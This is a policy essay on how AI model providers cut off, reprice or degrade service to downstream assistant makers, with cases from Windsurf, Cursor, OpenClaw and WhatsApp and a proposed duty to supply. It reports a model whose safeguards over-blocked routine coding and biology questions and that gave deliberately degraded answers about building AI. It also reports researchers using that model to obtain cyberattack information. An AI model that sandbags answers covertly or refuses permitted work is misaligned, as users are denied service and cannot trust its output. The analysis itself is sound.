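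Lingo's form resembles the box a developer ticks to accept an AI provider's usage policies. To get more than a promise, a provider could confirm that a customer exists and sells what it claims to sell. When a service such as OpenRouter resells access to models, the provider could vet the reseller, and the reseller could vet its own customers. The New Hampshire calls show the risk of this arrangement, because Lingo relied on Life to do the checking and nobody verified that it did. A provider should therefore check a sample of its resellers' records rather than accept their word.

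An assistant maker could also use signatures with different levels to indicate what it knows about a user's age. It could label each request to show whether it had verified the user as an adult, had only the user's stated age, or had no information about age. The provider could then apply its rules for teenagers to everyone not verified as an adult, without receiving a name or date of birth. As with calls, the labels would be of little use unless false ones were penalized.

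Tracing would work even under agreements that have the provider store no text. A carrier can trace a call it never recorded, because it needs only the time, the phone numbers and the name of the company that passed it the call. A model provider could keep a record of which account sent each request and when. If an assistant placed thousands of fraudulent calls, investigators could then work back from the telephone company to the assistant maker and then to the provider. The provider could look for the same customer under other names.

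The threat of being cut off would be much weaker for an assistant maker than for a telephone company, which needs other carriers to reach anyone outside its own network. An assistant maker can switch models, as FoloToy did. If governments created a shared list of suspended customers, the FCC's procedure would be a better guide than a private agreement among providers, because a public agency gives notice, considers the company's response and doesn't sell an assistant itself.

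### Why identity checks are not enough

The robocall rules mostly concern who is calling and whether they may use the number. Carriers can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of very short calls, but they do not normally listen to the calls. Equivalent checks at an AI provider could expose a fraudster who opens fifty accounts. They would not have made Kumma safe, because the bear's maker was a real company selling a real toy. Labelling its requests accurately would not have changed the model's output unless the provider had acted on the label.

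A conversation with a suicidal user may also look normal except for its words. A company's software has to examine those words, which intrudes on privacy in a way that checking a caller's number does not, even if the software keeps no copy.

A model provider can also be responsible for content in a way that a phone carrier is not. Lingo could have questioned the caller's number, but it did not write the message or imitate the president. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, suspended the account used to make the recording. Such a company can refuse to clone a president's voice before any carrier receives a call. When an assistant's answer is itself the harm, the model provider is closer to ElevenLabs than to Lingo, and it remains responsible for what its model produces even if it knows its customer.

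## Disputes over access to AI models and platforms

Unlike telephone companies, which answer to the FCC, AI companies normally decide for themselves when to cut off a customer, within the terms of a contract they wrote. Since mid-2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have restricted products that competed with their own. In most of these disputes, the company's stated reason had little to do with safety.

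### Anthropic's restrictions on Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf is a coding assistant that offers models from several companies. In early June 2025, Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct supply of three Claude models. Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had always been willing to pay. Users on free plans and trials could then use Claude only with their own API key. Windsurf warned other users of possible shortages while it bought capacity from other companies hosting Claude, and it cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

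A few days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the reported deal was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. A shortage could explain why Anthropic rationed Claude, but not why it chose Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition bought the company instead. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

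According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had also been using its coding assistant, Claude Code, before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of Anthropic's terms. Those terms, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, forbid customers to use the service to "build a competing product". OpenAI said its testing was standard industry practice and called the decision disappointing.

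No OpenAI customer lost an assistant over this, and Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported. This access is valuable because a competitor has the skill and motive to find a model's faults, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

The ban on competing products could affect many companies besides OpenAI, because Claude is a general assistant and almost any other assistant competes with it to some degree. The State of AI (2026), a small industry site, describes the ban as broader than OpenAI's and Google's terms, which restrict the use of their models to train other models.

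### OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

Cursor, another coding assistant, also lost a supplier after a change of owner. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The 76-day notice period was the longest the contract provided for. OpenAI also withheld its forthcoming Astra model from Cursor.

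After OpenAI cut off Cursor's access to its models, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said they handled only about 5% of the platform's traffic, according to Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*. Anthropic increased the capacity it gave Cursor. Developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, under separate contracts with OpenAI, which suggests that OpenAI distrusted SpaceX rather than the developers.

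OpenAI's reason is hard to test because it is a prediction about what SpaceX would do. The decision also helps OpenAI commercially by strengthening Codex, its own coding assistant, according to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). European law offers Cursor little help because the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

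### OpenClaw and the end of flat-rate access

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a model into a personal agent. Many people ran it on a Claude subscription, which has a fixed monthly price. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped including OpenClaw usage in subscriptions and began charging subscribers for it separately. Anthropic said it would extend the change to other third-party agent tools within weeks.

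Anthropic told customers that tools such as OpenClaw put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). This is plausible, since an agent can send requests all night, unlike a person typing. But The Next Web (2026) reported that some users now faced costs up to 50 times higher. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* put the cost of a heavy user's assistant at $25 to $50 a day and found it unacceptable. Anthropic offered a one-time credit. OpenClaw's creator called the change a betrayal of open-source developers, though by then he worked for OpenAI.

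OpenClaw still worked with Claude, so this was a dispute about price. Anthropic's subscriptions continued to cover its own agent, Claude Code. If Claude Code uses much less computing power per subscriber than OpenClaw did, the different prices reflect different costs. If it uses about as much, Anthropic is charging only its competitor's users for heavy use that its own agent also causes. Outsiders can't tell which is true without Anthropic's usage figures.

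### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp was only a distribution channel for ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's own models. Meta carried the messages through an interface that airlines and shops also use to talk to their customers. A model provider's usual reasons for controlling an assistant, such as preventing its model from helping with weapons, therefore don't apply to Meta here.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms of that interface to ban "AI Providers" from using it whenever AI was the main service on offer, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. New chatbots were banned immediately, and existing ones had until 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained. Meta said chatbots had strained systems that it hadn't designed for them, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms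 That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025).

More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and OpenAI told them to move to its own apps (*Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp*, 2025). The ban also covered Luzia, made by a Spanish company, and Poke, which books travel and drafts emails by text message much as Instinct does. OpenAI offered to contribute money and staff to running the infrastructure, and Luzia's maker asked Meta to exempt some kinds of message. Neither proposal had any effect, according to the full decision of the Italian Competition Authority (2025). Meta's refusal makes the strain on its infrastructure a weaker excuse, because it could have dealt with that strain directly by capping messages or charging for them.

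Italy's competition authority acted first. In July 2025 it began investigating whether Meta had abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November, and on 24 December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, 2025). The European Commission opened its own case in December for the rest of the European Economic Area.

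In March 2026 Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). In April the Commission extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The Italian authority closed its own case on 8 June, according to Armellini's *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (2026).

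The next day the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appears to dominate consumer messaging in Europe and to have closed "an infrastructure developed for and previously open to third parties". That earlier openness matters in law because, in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to open a platform it built for others to use, even if they could survive without it. American antitrust law was less help against Verizon, which had never voluntarily rented out its network.

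The order is temporary and is not a finding that Meta broke the law. It lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta could face fines of up to 10% of its annual turnover for disobeying. The order was only the second of its kind under competition rules that date from 2003.

Meta said it would appeal and complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The objection has some force, because if an airline pays for the same kind of message, equal treatment would mean charging OpenAI the same price. The Commission chose the old terms to preserve the market while it investigated, and because setting a fair price would have taken longer.

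Meta filed its appeal with the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026). An appeal does not suspend the order unless the court says so. The Commission published its full decision in October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the decision rejects Meta's claims that technical pressure justified the ban and that rivals don't need WhatsApp. The order protects access to users in Europe, so it would not help if Meta excluded Instinct from WhatsApp in the United States.

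### Weaker models, reserved models and retired services

A provider can also keep supplying an assistant maker but give it worse service. Anthropic does this openly with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Since July, the model's safeguards have blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that the safeguards also caught basic biology questions and routine coding. Anthropic acknowledged the coding problem and promised to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

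The same article says that when Fable 5 was released, it gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models. This raises a sharper competition concern, because many of the people who ask such questions work for Anthropic's competitors. There may also be a safety reason to slow that kind of work. But a deliberately poor answer is harder for an assistant maker to deal with than a refusal. The maker can try another model after a refusal, but it may not recognize that an answer was degraded, and may blame its own software or pass the mistake on to a user.

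Anthropic also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. That is a sound reason for monitoring, but the requirement also means that an assistant maker must let Anthropic hold a month of its traffic to use the model, even if the two companies compete.

Some models are not on general sale. Anthropic mostly limits Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). In April, it first gave an earlier version to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers found them. A power company and a travel start-up have different risks and needs, so treating them differently is reasonable. OpenAI, by contrast, refused to give Astra to Cursor because of who owned Cursor.

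Providers also retire services that assistants depend on. On 26 August 2026, after a year's notice, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which stored conversations for developers. Kilo (2026), a company that sells a coding tool, reports that developers had to export stored conversations by hand and that the automation company Zapier withdrew its features built on the service the same day. This suggests that moving off a retired service can be disruptive even with long notice.

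| Practice | Documented | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | Anthropic sends some cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, along with some routine coding | That it reroutes competitors' requests more often than others |
| Degraded answers | Fable 5 gave worse answers about building powerful AI | That the aim was to hold back competitors |
| Reserved models | Anthropic vets most customers for Mythos 5; OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor | That vetting favours commercial partners over equally safe applicants |
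| Retirement | OpenAI closed the Assistants API without an automated way to move | That OpenAI chose the date to hurt rivals |

### How an assistant maker could test for discrimination

An assistant maker that suspects unfair treatment can start by logging each request's response time, any errors or refusals, and the name of the model that replied. If the provider does not disclose when it substitutes a weaker model, the maker has to infer this from the speed and quality of answers, which is much less reliable. Providers could easily remove that uncertainty by labelling every answer with the model that produced it.

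The most informative test changes only which customer sends the requests. Suppose a coding assistant sends 2,000 harmless requests through its own account, and an auditor sends the same requests, with the same system prompt, through an account unconnected to any competitor. The provider reroutes 6% of the assistant's requests and 3% of the auditor's. Chance typically produces a gap of about 0.65 percentage points in samples of that size, so a 3-point gap is strong evidence that the provider treats the accounts differently. With 100 requests each, chance typically produces a gap of about 3 points, so the same result would be weak evidence.

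An independent tester should run the second account, partly because a provider's terms may forbid customers from opening one under another name. In New York, KPMG posed as a telephone company for the same purpose. Even a clear gap between the accounts should be explained before anyone calls it discrimination. For example, the provider may have tightened the filter on the assistant's account after catching the assistant's users attempting fraud.

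Comparing the competitor's product with the provider's own assistant is also useful, but the results are harder to interpret because the assistant has its own system prompt and filters. If both products receive the same harmless requests and only the competitor's are rerouted, the provider should have to explain why. A filter that hurts a rival more doesn't by itself show unfair treatment, because a security company's customers will trigger a cybersecurity filter more often than a recipe app's customers, even if the provider applies it identically.

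Experts could also grade a set of requests by danger without knowing which ones the provider had blocked. A good safety filter should block a much larger share of the dangerous requests than of the harmless ones. If it blocks many harmless requests about building coding assistants but few equally harmless ones about chemistry, the provider's commercial interests become a more likely explanation for the blocking.

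The timing of a restriction is also evidence of whether it is a safety measure. Claude was no more dangerous inside Windsurf after Bloomberg's report than before it, so the cutoff could not have been a response to a new hazard. A restriction looks much more like a safety measure if it follows the discovery of an attack and the provider relaxes it after getting a better filter.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

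On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not demanded a general shutdown. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

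Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

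The government allowed some official organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared, and reached customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon after.

Assistants built only on Fable 5 stopped working without warning, but their makers still owed customers a service. A company with 10,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would spend about $127,000 refunding them for 19 days, and would also lose revenue from customers who left. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but a provider that obeys a government order will normally have a good defence against a claim for such losses. Contracts like OpenAI's also cap what a customer can recover.

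The assistant makers could have had legal duties of their own. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies that build such a model into their tools may have to prevent foreign nationals from reaching it through those tools. This might apply to a London customer of an American travel assistant, or to a Canadian engineer in the assistant maker's own office. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so its customers did not have to sort their users by nationality that evening.

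The assistant maker is best placed to keep its product running because it can arrange a backup model in advance. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an assistant that could fall back on Opus 4.8 would have kept working, though less capably. But an untested backup can create new dangers. For example, a companion app that switched models overnight might lose the crisis responses its maker had tested. The maker should therefore run the same safety tests on the backup before relying on it.

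Anthropic could have reduced the damage only if it had known more about its users. An assistant maker could in principle vouch for those users, as an originating telephone company vouches for a caller. But few makers collect people's nationality, and requiring them to would intrude on every user's privacy to prepare for a rare order. The government was better placed to limit the harm, because it could have allowed a few days for a less drastic solution unless the danger was immediate. Anthropic's account of the evidence suggests it wasn't, and the government has not published a detailed reply to that account.

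### The case for a duty to supply

*AI Neutrality* (2026), a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, uses the Windsurf case to argue that model providers should have to treat the companies that build on their models neutrally. Its main concern is that providers can hold back innovation whenever it conflicts with their financial interests. A start-up that might one day compete with its supplier, or be bought by a company that does, has to plan for losing access to its model just as it succeeds, and investors will notice this risk too.

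A standing duty would also be faster, because an assistant maker could object on the first day. Ribera said that the market for assistants could tip toward one company before an investigation ended, yet the Commission's order against Meta took almost eight months from the change in terms. Equal treatment would reduce the temptation to use clumsy filters, much as equivalence of inputs reduced BT's temptation to provide bad service.

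However, the WhatsApp order is a weak precedent for such a duty. It rests on Meta's apparent dominance of consumer messaging, where people stay because their friends do. Windsurf would have had to show that Anthropic dominated a market, even though OpenAI and Google sold comparable models. Showing dominance would be even harder for Cursor if OpenAI supplies only 5% of its traffic.

### Competition, switching and dangerous customers

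Opponents of a duty to deal can point to how well the two coding assistants coped. Windsurf offered Gemini within days and had Claude back within six weeks. Anthropic gave Cursor more capacity as soon as OpenAI withdrew. Where several good models compete, a supplier that drops a customer loses the revenue to a rival, and a regulator who forces it to deal may only protect a weak product.

But the two companies had already built their software to work with many models. A developer whose assistant was closely tuned to one model's behavior would need new prompts and new safety tests, and might have five days to do the work. Competition among suppliers is also less reassuring when they share an interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding assistants, so a coding start-up that leaves one of them for another still depends on a competitor. The start-up could avoid this by using a model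 with downloadable weights, but the model would perform less well and the start-up would have to run the safety controls itself.

Another objection to a duty to supply everyone is that a provider may not have enough chips to do so. The duty could also force Anthropic to slow service to a hospital to serve a rival. A rule about sharing shortages would be easier to justify. If capacity fell by a fifth, the provider could cut every comparable customer's allowance by a fifth, including its own assistant's. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have rationed Claude in June 2025, but it could not have placed so much of the shortage on Windsurf.

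Providers also have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their models by training on the models' answers. A narrow ban on such training would protect that interest, whereas a ban on every competing product would let a provider refuse to supply nearly any assistant maker it chose.

The strongest reason to limit a provider's duty to its customers is that it must be able to cut off dangerous ones quickly. OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of the report on its toy bear, and a rule requiring a hearing first would have left the toy in operation until then. The law could allow immediate suspension for a specific danger, but require the provider to give its reasons within a few days and then face a fast independent review. An ownership change or a plan to launch a competing product would not count as a danger, so the provider would have to give ordinary notice, such as the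 76 days Cursor received.

A duty to supply would also need to let providers keep limits on how their models are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of Claude without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If equal access meant that any customer could set its own terms, a provider could not refuse such requests. A rule that required only equal treatment would avoid this, because a provider could deny those uses to all customers without discriminating.
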